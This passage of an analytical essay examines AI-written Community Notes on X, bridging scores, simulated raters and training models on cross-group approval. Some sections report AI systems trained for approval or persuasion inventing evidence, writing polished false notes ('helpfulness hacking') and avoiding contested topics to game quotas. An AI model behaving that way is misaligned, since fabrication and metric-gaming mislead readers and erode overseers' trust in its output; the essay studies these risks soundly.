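That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the random method had access to the real answers and the models didn't. Some stronger models and more elaborate prompts came close to the random method or beat it, but none did as well as a statistical method that also used the correlations between answers. The people the models miss may include those with unusual combinations of views, such as a Democrat who opposes gun control. These people can matter a great deal when a system is meant to find agreement across parties.

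*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and still concluded that researchers should use simulated samples "only with great caution".

### From survey answers to bridging scores

No published study appears to have tested whether models playing partisans can predict which texts real people on both sides will accept. The survey studies are indirect evidence, because someone can disagree with a policy and still find a note about it helpful.

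*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer, since it asked models whether they endorsed political messages. Giving the models partisan personas made their endorsements more polarised, especially when the messages used persuasion techniques. But real partisans also disagree about such messages, so the more polarised endorsements aren't necessarily less accurate.

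A model can also judge notes without simulating a particular person. In *Better with Experience*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare AI-written and human-written notes about health. Its preferences matched those of a majority of human judges 91% of the time. This is good evidence that it can predict a majority's preference, but the study didn't test whether it can predict approval from people who usually disagree with one another.

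The survey errors would affect some bridging scores more than others. Suppose 80% of real Democrats and 60% of real Republicans approve of a note, and the simulated partisans double the gap, to 90% and 50%. The midpoint is still 70%, so a score that works like the note intercept hardly changes. But a score that takes the lower approval rate falls from 60% to 50%, and one that multiplies the two rates falls from 0.48 to 0.45.

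Popular notes can score too low even when the score is the midpoint of the two parties' approval rates, because approval can't exceed 100%. Suppose 95% of real Democrats and 65% of real Republicans approve of a note, and the simulation doubles that gap. Keeping the midpoint at 80% would require rates of 110% and 50%. Approval among simulated Democrats stops at 100%, so the midpoint falls to 75%.

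The lack of variety within each simulated party could be a bigger problem. If simulated members of the same party all give the same answer, simulating 1,000 partisans is hardly more informative than simulating one from each party. A note that 55% of real Republicans like may then get votes from 100% of simulated Republicans, while one that 45% like gets none.

### The best of a hundred

Even a reasonably accurate simulated rater will overestimate the candidate it chooses, because the highest predicted score usually reflects both a good candidate and a prediction error in its favor.

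Suppose the true quality of the candidates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the predictions do too. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the variances add, so the predictions have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's predicted quality is about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5, above the mean.

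Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of predictions, so on average they also contribute equally to the winner's lead. The winner's true quality is only about 1.8, and the rest of its lead comes from error in its favor.

| Number of candidates | Winner's predicted quality | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

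In this example, choosing from more candidates still improves the winner, but the overestimate of its quality grows just as quickly. The predictions are therefore useful for choosing a candidate but not for judging how good it is.

When a system picks the candidate note with the highest predicted intercept, that prediction tends to be too high, which matters if the system compares it with a fixed threshold. Suppose the candidates for a post have true intercepts that average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the prediction errors have the same standard deviation. The top pick from 100 candidates will have a predicted intercept of about 0.43 and a true one of about 0.34. The prediction is above the threshold of 0.40, but human ratings would probably leave the note undecided.

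Similarly, every Supernote in the human test had a predicted intercept above 0.4, but the team measured an average of 0.32. Selection error probably explains part of the difference. Other possible reasons are that each Supernote got only about five ratings, which lowers its score, and that paid participants may judge notes differently from X's volunteers.

A designer who knows how large the errors usually are can correct for them. In the example, this means halving the winner's predicted lead over the average candidate. The most reliable check is to have people rate the winner, because their ratings were not used to choose it.

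### Errors that every juror shares

A larger jury helps when jurors make different mistakes. If 100 jurors each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. The candidate they rate highest out of 100 would then have a predicted quality of 2.52 and a true quality of 2.50.

But simulated jurors often make the same mistakes. If s is the standard deviation of the error they all share, p is the standard deviation of each juror's own error, and J is the number of jurors, then

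variance of the jury's error = s² + p²/J

A larger jury reduces only the second term. If s and p are both 1, the standard deviation of the jury's error is 1.41 with one juror, 1.05 with ten and 1.005 with 100. It never falls below 1, so even with a million jurors, the winner would have a predicted quality of 3.5 and a true quality of 1.8.

Supernotes is vulnerable to this problem because one network simulates every juror. If a candidate note cites a real page that doesn't support its claim, no simulated juror can notice, however many there are, because the network doesn't read the page. In a human jury, someone might catch the error by opening the link or because they already know the subject.

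The network's only inputs about each juror are a rater factor and a leniency, so it also makes the same predictions for a nurse and an accountant who share both values. Adding jurors improves the estimate of what the network would predict for the whole community, but it doesn't add to what the network has learned.

Using several models could help if they make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text may share many of them. Testing the jury on ordinary notes may not reveal the problem, since a rare error matters most in the candidates that win because of it. Designers therefore need human ratings of the winners as well as of typical notes.

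### Predicted consent and real consent

Even if a model accurately predicted that people would approve a text, it would still be unclear whether a system could treat the text as approved on that basis.

Good predictions of how everyone would vote might represent the public better than the real votes of the few who take part. Few people rate any given note, and those who do may be unusual. Revel and Pénigaud report that only about 8% to 13% of people invited to citizens' assemblies typically accept. *Habermolt* would replace votes with predictions, and other researchers have proposed simulating whole citizens' assemblies and using the results to decide which values AI systems should follow.

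Revel and Pénigaud oppose using predictions this way. They argue that voters can understand how a vote counts but can't check whether a language model has given everyone's views equal weight. A model also can't take responsibility for a decision or answer to the people it affects. If people believe that the system knows what they want better than they do, they may stop challenging it.

The argument about transparency is weaker for Community Notes, where few raters understand the formula that combines their ratings. But an expert can at least repeat the calculation from X's public data. When a language model supplies a rating in a person's place, there is no rating from that person to check it against.

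A further objection to replacing human raters with language models is that people change their minds. In the Habermas Machine experiments, group members' views moved closer together as they read and criticised statements. A prediction based on what people wrote at the start could miss that change, and those people would not have the discussion that caused it.

Consent can also authorize an action, which a prediction can't. A shop may correctly predict that a customer will buy a coat and reasonably use the prediction to decide which coats to show her, but it can't charge her card before she agrees to buy one.

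Predictions are therefore much easier to defend for screening drafts than for making final decisions. The Habermas Machine uses them only for screening, so group members can still vote against a draft that was wrongly predicted to do well. Li and colleagues similarly propose using predicted ratings to train the models that write Community Notes, but not to decide which notes appear. Revel also co-wrote that paper, so the two works are not entirely independent support for this view.

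Raters still have no say over the drafts that screening removes. One safeguard is to send them a random sample of those drafts. Suppose a system rejects 1,000 drafts and sends raters 50 of them. If raters find five of the 50 helpful, the system has probably rejected about 100 good drafts, though the sample is so small that the true number could be from about 40 to 210. The test takes some of the raters' time, but it lets them correct the system when it is too strict.

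The hardest case is a temporary decision, in which a platform would show a note as soon as its predicted score is high enough and remove it if human raters later disagree. This could get corrections to readers while a post is still spreading. But because of selection error, raters would reject some of these notes, and many readers would never find out. Seeing a note already on display might also influence the raters.

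A platform could reasonably decide that speed is worth those risks, particularly in an emergency. But it would have to label such notes as predictions, because X tells readers that people from different perspectives found a note helpful, which isn't true until those people have rated it.

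## Using a bridging score to train a language model

Choosing the best of a hundred drafts requires writing and scoring a hundred drafts for every post. A developer could instead use the scores to train the model so that its first draft resembles the highest-scoring drafts. Each text then takes less computation, but scoring mistakes affect more of the model's writing. Selecting among drafts doesn't change the model, so a developer can drop a bad scorer without retraining the model. Training builds the scorer's preferences into everything the model writes, including texts that nobody will score.

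Human raters still have to approve a Community Note, however X trained the model that wrote it. But a chatbot's answer goes straight to the person who asked, so people on the other side of an issue may be able to influence it only during training.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li and colleagues call their proposal *reinforcement learning from community feedback*, or RLCF. They outline it without testing it. For each post, training would work like this:

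1. The language model writes a note.
2. A reward model predicts how various kinds of people would rate the note, much as the simulated jury in Supernotes does.
3. The system combines the predicted ratings into an expected note intercept.
4. Training makes notes with a high expected intercept more likely in future.

A developer could skip the second step and train a model to predict the intercept directly. But each note has only one intercept and may have dozens of ratings, so predicting ratings gives the reward model more to learn from. It also lets the platform change how it combines the ratings without training a new reward model.

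To see how this differs from ordinary preference training, suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Should our city charge drivers to enter the centre?" Of 100 raters, 80 support a charge and 20 oppose it. Answer P argues for the charge. Answer Q explains how the charge would affect traffic and who would pay it.

| | 80 supporters | 20 opponents | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of P | 90% | 20% | 76% |
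| Approve of Q | 75% | 70% | 74% |
| Prefer P to Q | 70% | 10% | 58% |

Ordinary training pools the preferences, so the reward model scores P higher than Q by ln(58/42), or about 0.32. If the two groups have rater factors of +1 and −1, the baseline is 0.3 and there are no penalty terms, the expected intercepts are 0.25 for P and 0.425 for Q. RLCF therefore favours Q.

Training can make a model give the same answer almost every time, even if that answer has only a small lead. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has weight β, ideal training multiplies the odds of P over Q by e^(lead/β). If the model was equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, it will write P about 96% of the time after training, although only 58% of raters preferred it.

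The pooled reward may not even reflect the average person. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the opinions implied by reward models with those of survey respondents and found that the models matched some demographic groups better than others. The order of the groups was similar across the reward models tested, so switching to another model would do little to help the groups matched worst.

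RLCF also exaggerates small differences in score. Suppose a bland note has an expected intercept of 0.45 and a more vivid one has 0.42. With a weak penalty (β = 0.01), a model that was equally likely to write either note before training would write the bland one 95% of the time afterward. That 0.03 difference is only a third of the average error in Supernotes' predicted intercepts.

Li and colleagues expect this kind of convergence if the expected intercept is the only reward. They suggest also rewarding notes with an unusual style, framing or line of research, using human-written notes as examples. They give no formula, but the simplest would be

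reward = expected intercept + λ × novelty

where λ sets how much novelty counts. If novelty runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, the vivid note with a novelty of 0.5 scores 0.47 and beats the bland note, which has a novelty of zero. But a very strange note with an expected intercept of 0.36 and a novelty of 1 scores 0.46, so it beats the bland note as well, even though raters would probably leave it unpublished. A designer might therefore count novelty only for notes expected to pass the threshold of 0.40. Those notes would also need fresh human ratings, because a reward model has the least evidence about notes unlike any that people have rated.

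### What X has disclosed about CN Grok

The closest thing to RLCF in use is probably CN Grok, one of the two models that write notes for X's Community Writer. Miller and colleagues report that X gave it extra training on Community Notes data, using information about what people had found helpful, to improve its research, judgment and presentation.

The Helpfulness Rejector, which predicts a note's status, could serve as a reward model, but Miller and colleagues don't say that X used it to train CN Grok. They also don't disclose the training method, the amount of data, or whether X rewarded novelty. They have published the training code for two of the Community Writer's smaller models, but they mention only the prompts for the writing models.

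They also don't say whether the training took raters' viewpoints into account, and CN Grok is an example of bridging only if it did. "What people previously found helpful" could mean notes that became public, in which case the model learned from cross-group approval, or individual helpful ratings, in which case it learned from a pooled signal.

It is also unclear how well the training worked, because the Community Writer's overall success rate depends on both writing models, the rejectors and the deletion of weak notes. X could isolate CN Grok's contribution by comparing its drafts with those of Grok 4.20, the other writing model, since raters also see a random sample of Grok 4.20's drafts. Miller and colleagues give no results for this comparison.

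Outsiders would have trouble running their own test because X's terms forbid them to train foundation models on its content. Li and colleagues describe the open Community Notes data as a "unique testbed" for new training methods, and researchers have trained small networks on the ratings, including the one in Supernotes. Using such a network's scores to train a large language model might break X's rule, though the wording doesn't clearly cover indirect use. A lab that wanted to try RLCF would need X's permission or ratings from somewhere else.

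Keith Coleman of X also described Collaborative Notes to Engadget as "continuous learning from community feedback". De and colleagues document a narrower process, in which contributors' suggestions change the next version of one note. Any lasting effect on Grok would require X to train on those suggestions later.

### Other training on community feedback

Outside X, no published study appears to have trained a language model on approval from people who disagree with one another. DeepMind's 2022 consensus-writing model came close, but its developers fine-tuned the generator on quality ratings and used predicted agreement only to choose among its statements. Several projects from 2026 include parts of this approach.

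*LLUMI* (2026) describes a model that writes supportive replies to Reddit posts about mental health. The model first learned to imitate 42,503 well-received comments. It then learned from 4,390 pairs of comments, each pair from the same thread, with one comment scoring better than the other. This step used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model from such pairs without a separate reward model. A further round of training used human evaluations.

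A comment's score was its upvotes minus its downvotes, so a comment with 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes beat one with 15 upvotes and no downvotes, by 20 to 15. This score reflects community feedback, but it isn't a bridging score. An outsider couldn't calculate a bridging score from the votes, because Reddit doesn't publish who cast each one.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) aims for political balance but doesn't use human approval in the reward. An AI judge compares each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning reference point for the topic and gives the highest reward to answers midway between them. Unhelpful answers get no reward, so the model can't succeed by refusing. The trained model scored better on the paper's two consistency measures than every frontier model tested. However, people on both sides can still dislike an answer midway between their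 positions.

Some preference data are labelled by political group, but developers can use them to adapt a model to one group instead of rewarding answers that appeal across groups. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) covers models adapted to a single group, such as Democrats, Republicans, or people without a college education. The same labels could support a bridging reward if Democrats and Republicans had judged the same answers.

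A note writer can also learn from experience without any change to the model. In the system built by Fu and colleagues, an AI judge reviews each completed health note. The system then stores lessons, such as checking the original source and denominator of a statistic, and retrieves them when a similar claim appears. People can read or delete a stored lesson, which is much harder to do with what a model learned in training. However, the judge assesses qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness and doesn't predict whether opposing camps would approve.

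### Collective Constitutional AI

In the best-documented case of bridging affecting a model's training, the effect was indirect. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The two organisations selected rules with a bridging score, then trained a model to follow them.

The method builds on Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which uses a list of written principles called a constitution. A model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These choices replace human preferences in the part of training meant to make the model harmless.

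In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced Anthropic's constitution with a public one. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis to vote on 21 sample statements and on one another's proposals. They had to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before adding a statement.

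Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that it couldn't turn into training principles, which left 275 statements. One rejected proposal was that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The team ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, which is the product of the two groups' rates of agreement. They kept the highest-ranked statements until these contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement could reach it with about 85% agreement in both groups, but even with unanimous support in one group, it needed about 72% in the other.

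*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". This overstates the larger group's power over the smaller one, which could block any principle that more than 28% of its members didn't accept. But the objection does apply to minorities that don't form a group of their own. If a minority made up 15% of each group and opposed a principle, the principle would still pass.

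The vote was also a fairly easy test of bridging because the participants agreed about most things. For the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points, as it would be if 87.5% agreed and 12.5% disagreed. Selecting principles by a simple average might have produced nearly the same set. Huang and colleagues published the votes, so anyone can check this.

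The team then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

To compare the two constitutions, the team trained a model on each and kept everything else the same, including the human feedback used to make the models helpful.

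| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating from human comparisons) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating from human comparisons) | 0 | 22 |

The difference in harmlessness was only just statistically significant. On the usual Elo scale, 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, especially disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, whereas the other model refused to answer.

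The public model's answers to survey questions matched the opinions of every American political group slightly less well than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, which fits the public's preference for impartiality.

None of these tests measured whether the two opinion groups approved of the resulting model. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution either, and *C3AI* (2025), a later work on writing and testing constitutions, notes the same gap. Both groups accepted principles, but training relied on a model's interpretation of them, which neither group had voted on. For example, one principle in the public constitution is to choose the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible". Supporters and opponents of immigration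 could both vote for that and still disagree about which of two answers is unbiased. The constitution also had no rule for which principle takes priority when two conflict.

The indirect route has advantages over RLCF. A thousand people can vote on 275 short rules far faster than they could judge thousands of answers, and the rules apply to questions no participant thought of. People can also read the finished constitution and object to it, whereas they would struggle to find out what a reward model had learned.

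### What came after the public constitution

The main experiment produced a research model, but Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratic AI is Possible* that Anthropic also used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. Their framework grades how much power a developer hands over, from level 0, where the developer decides alone, to level 5, where a democratic system also decides when and how to consult the public. This case seems to fit level 1, where the process informs the developer but doesn't bind it.

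Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, and calls the version it published in January 2026 the final authority on how Claude should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists its lead authors, other contributors and several Claude models, and acknowledges colleagues and external reviewers. It is therefore mainly the work of the company and its advisers, unlike the public constitution of 2023.

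For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It found broad agreement and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. This, too, lets the public influence written rules while the company decides what to adopt.

### The data needed beyond notes

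Li and colleagues hope Community Notes could become a foundation for pluralistic alignment. So far, the evidence that bridging works as a signal comes mostly from corrective notes of at most 280 characters attached to public posts. Many people rate the same note, and they have rated enough other notes for the algorithm to estimate their viewpoints.

Ordinary chatbot feedback has neither property. If a million users each rate ten answers from their own private conversations, the developer gets ten million ratings, but no two are of the same answer. When a user dislikes an answer, the ratings can't show whether the answer was bad, the user was harsh, or the user's side would dislike it while the other side approved, and collecting more of them wouldn't help.

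A developer needs both sides to rate only enough of the same answers to train a reward model, which can then score new ones. Existing preference data are poorly suited to this. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that participants in the PRISM dataset each wrote their own prompts and didn't give their positions on the issues. Another dataset, Community Alignment, contains no political prompts.

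Stray and colleagues collected the missing ratings in a dataset called PARETO. They took 200 questions on 20 divisive American issues from Reddit posts and generated eight answers to each. 7,434 people gave their own positions on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. Nobody has yet reported training a model on these ratings, but they provide an example of a cross-group signal outside fact-checking.

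The proposed measure, *maximum equal approval*, first discards any answer if there is another that one side likes more and the other side likes at least as much. It then picks the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, written from the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
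| GPT, written from the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The answer with a paragraph for each side came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. An answer can therefore win approval across groups on questions of value as well as fact, and people's approval was on average less than 0.10 lower than for an answer that took their own side.

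But the winning answers succeeded by giving each side its own paragraph, whereas a good Community Note gives everyone the same fact, such as the correct date of a photograph. A model trained on notes might learn to cite good sources and avoid loaded words, which would help with many questions, but it would see few examples of how to present two moral positions fairly. A model trained on PARETO might learn to give every question two sides, even when the question has a factual answer. Stray and colleagues deliberately left out purely factual disputes, so their results can't show whether one reward would work for both factual and moral questions.

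Viewpoints learned from notes may not carry over either. In PARETO, positions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main liberal–conservative axis, so a developer could learn little from a single rater factor about who is on which side of those issues. Asking people their position on each issue solves this, but someone must first identify the issue and its sides.

PARETO is also small for training. Its eight answers to each of 200 questions make 5,600 possible pairs, more than the 4,390 that LLUMI used, but each answer has only about 19 raters, or nine or ten from each side if the sides are equal in size. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, one side's average rating of an answer has a standard error of about 0.1, which is larger than many of the differences a reward model would have to learn. All the examples also come from the same 20 issues.

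### Moral questions, advice and long conversations

On some moral disagreements, the two sides share little approval for a bridging score to measure. On abortion, the conservative side's approval was 26 percentage points lower for the balanced answer than for one that took its side. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people disapproving of any answer that includes the opposing view. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Training can produce the answer that such people dislike least, but their approval of it may still be low.

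With personal advice, there may be no obvious camps whose approval the answer needs, as when a woman asks whether to lend her brother money for a third time. A developer could look for a division in the ratings, perhaps between people who put family first and people who put financial caution first. An answer both groups liked might be more considerate than one that pleased only the larger group. But the woman knows her brother and will have to live with the result, so approval from strangers on both sides is weaker evidence of good advice than of a good public note.

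Long conversations are harder still because each user steers them differently. Opposing raters could read the same finished transcripts, but these would take longer to rate than notes. At a minute and a half per rating, ten ratings for each of 10,000 notes would take 2,500 hours. If a transcript takes ten minutes to read, the same number of ratings would take nearly 17,000 hours. The raters might also miss what the user wanted, because they hadn't taken part in the conversation.

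A single rating of a twenty-reply conversation doesn't show which reply caused the approval. Raters could score every reply, but that would cost more. Rating single replies out of context would be cheaper, but it would miss problems that build up gradually, such as when a chatbot starts with a fair account of both sides and agrees a little more with the user in each reply.

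## What happens when a model is optimised for cross-group approval

Even if a developer could collect enough ratings, training a model on them would make them weaker evidence of quality. Approval from people who usually disagree is evidence that a note is good because good notes win such approval more often than bad ones. This evidence weakens once writers learn to win approval in ways other than writing good notes.

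Suppose volunteers write 1,000 notes, of which 950 are accurate. Raters approve 10% of the accurate notes and 2% of the inaccurate ones, so the public sees 95 accurate notes and one inaccurate one. A model is then trained to write notes that raters approve. It also writes 950 accurate notes out of 1,000, but all its notes are better presented, and the same raters approve 20% of the accurate ones and 16% of the inaccurate ones. The public now sees 190 accurate notes and 8 inaccurate ones, so the share of published notes that are inaccurate has risen from about 1% to about 4%.

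Readers may still be better off, since they get twice as many accurate notes. But an accurate note is now only 1.25 times as likely to pass as an inaccurate one, down from five times. Further training can lead to *over-optimisation*, where the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls. This differs from selection error, in which simulated raters overestimate how much people will like a text, because here people's approval is real but mistaken.

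Organised groups of raters can corrupt the score. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, 5% to 20% of raters were enough to suppress the notes they targeted. But a model's own training can also corrupt the score, even when everyone acts in good faith.

### Persuasive notes that are false

Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model trained for high scores writes polished, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. They expect the risk to grow as models get better at assembling convincing evidence for almost any claim.

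Suppose a post says that burglaries in a city have doubled. An honest note says that police figures show a rise of 4%, and 70% of raters on each side find it helpful. A second draft adds the false claim that burglaries fell in every neighbouring city, which the linked page doesn't mention. This draft seems more informative, so 80% of the raters who don't open the link approve of it, compared with 10% of those who do. If 5% of raters on each side open the link, the false draft gets 76.5% approval, more than the honest one. The honest draft gets more approval only if more than one rater in seven opens the link.

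Bridging helps if the false detail embarrasses one party. If 30% of that party's supporters open the link, their approval falls to 59%. The midpoint between the two sides' approval rates is then about 68%, and the honest draft wins. But bridging gives no protection against a false detail that neither side has a reason to check. Training will favour such details if they happen to appear in the drafts that people like, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

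Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where changes that made language models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. They tested 19 models in experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. In one method, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that a reward model predicted would most change the person's mind. With open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2.2 points.

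Models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A model can therefore become more persuasive by making more claims than it can get right. A 280-character note has less room for this than a conversation. The reward model helped much less with commercial models, adding only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their replies were too alike for choosing among them to matter.

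Reinforcement learning can have a larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by another model. The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted.

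When the juror started out at 10%, training increased one prosecutor's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points, but it also increased invented evidence from about one claim per trial to more than six. The model invented evidence in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against the stubborn one. This is a bad sign for bridging, because a note's success depends most on approval from the people least inclined to give it.

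Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in belief, so the prosecutor could have improved honestly, but the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest arguments. As training continued, the model became worse at recognising its own inventions as false, so asking a trained model to check itself may not help much. However, the juror was a language model, and human raters may be harder to fool.

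AI writers on X have proposed false notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes one that claimed a video of a large protest in Boston in October 2025 was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but a screenshot of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz posted a tweet based on it that he later deleted. No study has yet shown that optimising AI writers for approval has led raters to pass more false notes.

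The best evidence on accuracy is still the study of COVID-19 vaccine notes that Miller and colleagues cite, which found that 97% were entirely accurate. Its reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, checked a random sample of 205 notes from the year after December 2022, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. With a sample of this size, the true figure is probably between 94% and 99%. This is good evidence that human-written notes were reliable on one well-researched subject, but it doesn't show how reliable notes would be if they were written by a model that had learned from years of ratings.

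Raters also reward things other than accuracy. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), which covers human-written notes, found that raters disproportionately marked notes used for debate or opinion as helpful. In the revisions of Collaborative Notes that De and colleagues studied, adopting a formatting suggestion was associated with a gain of 0.081 in the note intercept, about the same as adopting a suggestion that challenged the note's main claim. Whether the suggestions were verifiable made no clear difference. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that training a model on such scores would reward it for improving its formatting.

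### Checking accuracy separately

The obvious remedy is to measure accuracy separately and include it in the reward. Wei and colleagues got the best results by combining instructions on acceptable strategies, a small amount of training on honest examples, and penalties for misconduct. Training the model to detect fabrications didn't reliably make it more honest.

Penalties were practical in the trials because a judge could compare each claim with the list of evidence. For a Community Note, the nearest equivalent is to check each statement against the linked page. This would catch the invented detail about neighbouring cities, but not a true but misleading statement.

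*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives some idea of how much deception a check for false statements would miss. In its experiments, people and language models tried to persuade others of true or false answers. Only 1.4% of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones, so such a check would have caught most of the deception. But these persuaders faced no penalty for stating falsehoods. A model trained with one might switch to misleading statements, which were also the category on which the judges agreed least. Persuaders were also more likely to acknowledge the other person's position when arguing for a false answer, so a courteous tone is a poor guide to honesty.

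AI critics could help the raters themselves. Li and colleagues suggest having one model attack a note and another defend it. In the burglary example, this would show more raters that the link doesn't support the claim. If half the raters learned this, approval of the false draft would fall from 76.5% to 45%. But if the critic missed the same detail as the writer, approval would stay the same, or rise because raters thought someone had checked the note. X could test this by planting known errors in practice notes and giving the critic's comments to a random half of the raters.

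Experts could also audit a random sample of public notes so that X could see whether approval was still associated with accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 4%, they would need to check about 420 notes from before the change and 420 from after it, with each set twice the size of the vaccine sample. The experts would not be able to veto individual notes, a power many users would distrust.

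### Avoiding contested truths

A model can also raise its score by writing accurate notes about things nobody disputes. DiResta built her AI note writer to correct election rumours, but it has begun writing about health because she needed it to produce more notes. Raters like its notes on uncontroversial subjects such as the causes of body odour, but react badly when it writes that COVID-19 vaccines are safe.

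X's quota rewards this change of subject. The table shows how many notes a writer could submit with different mixtures of topics, assuming a hit rate of 5% for notes on election claims and 20% for notes on easy topics. "Net helpful" means notes rated helpful minus notes rated not helpful.

| Share of notes on elections | Overall hit rate | Notes a day | Election notes a day | Net helpful notes a day |
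|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 15 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Half | 12.5% | 125 | 62 | 16 |
| One third | 15% | 200 | 67 | 30 |
| None | 20% | 500 | 0 | 100 |

The writer on easy topics has four times the hit rate and 33 times the quota, so it produces 133 times as many net helpful notes. A developer who is paid or praised for the number of public notes therefore has an incentive to avoid elections entirely.

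But even a developer who cares only about elections should write mostly about other things, because with two easy notes for every election note, the writer can submit 67 election notes a day instead of 15. DiResta's decision therefore makes sense even if her goal hasn't changed. The raters, however, also have to read 133 notes a day that the writer submits mainly to raise its quota.

Contested notes had trouble passing long before X introduced this quota. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, *Science Advances*, July 2026) is the largest study of the problem. It analyses 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings, up to March 2025, and compares notes about four elections with all notes from the same period in the same country.

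| Election | Election notes rated helpful | All notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, raters found 39% of notes about scams and impersonation helpful. Prominent political accounts were especially hard to correct. Of Elon Musk's posts with at least one proposed note, about 3% received a public note. For posts by Kamala Harris's campaign, the share was below 0.1%.

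Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that the algorithm's scale matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they examined, so the algorithm was measuring the disagreement it was meant to measure. It withheld notes on divisive subjects because X designed it to require agreement across that divide, regardless of whether a note was true.

These figures don't show that the unpublished election notes were accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't check, and people may write worse notes during elections. But some accurate notes have clearly failed. The false claim about Spencer Pratt's votes in Los Angeles, which none of about fifty notes corrected, appeared in one post with 4.6 million views, according to DiResta. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that even after notes become public, those on high-stakes subjects are more likely to disappear again, and that displaying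 a note can make later ratings more polarised.

A more recent count suggests that AI writers haven't solved the problem. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, examined 189 posts on X containing false claims about the American midterm elections. Only 13 had a public note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). One post without a note, about voting hours in Dallas County, had been online for more than seven months.

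The count slightly understates how often notes appear, because people often delete posts that receive one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 33% of posts with a helpful note had disappeared, compared with 15% of posts whose notes had failed. If the midterm posts disappeared at the same rates, the share with a note was originally about 9%, not 7%. NewsGuard's figures also don't show how many of the other posts had a note waiting for approval, so the gap may be partly due to notes that nobody wrote and partly to notes that raters didn't approve.

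Optimisation will probably widen the gap, though nobody has measured this yet. For example, the Notable Post Model could easily learn to avoid correcting famous politicians because those corrections would waste quota.

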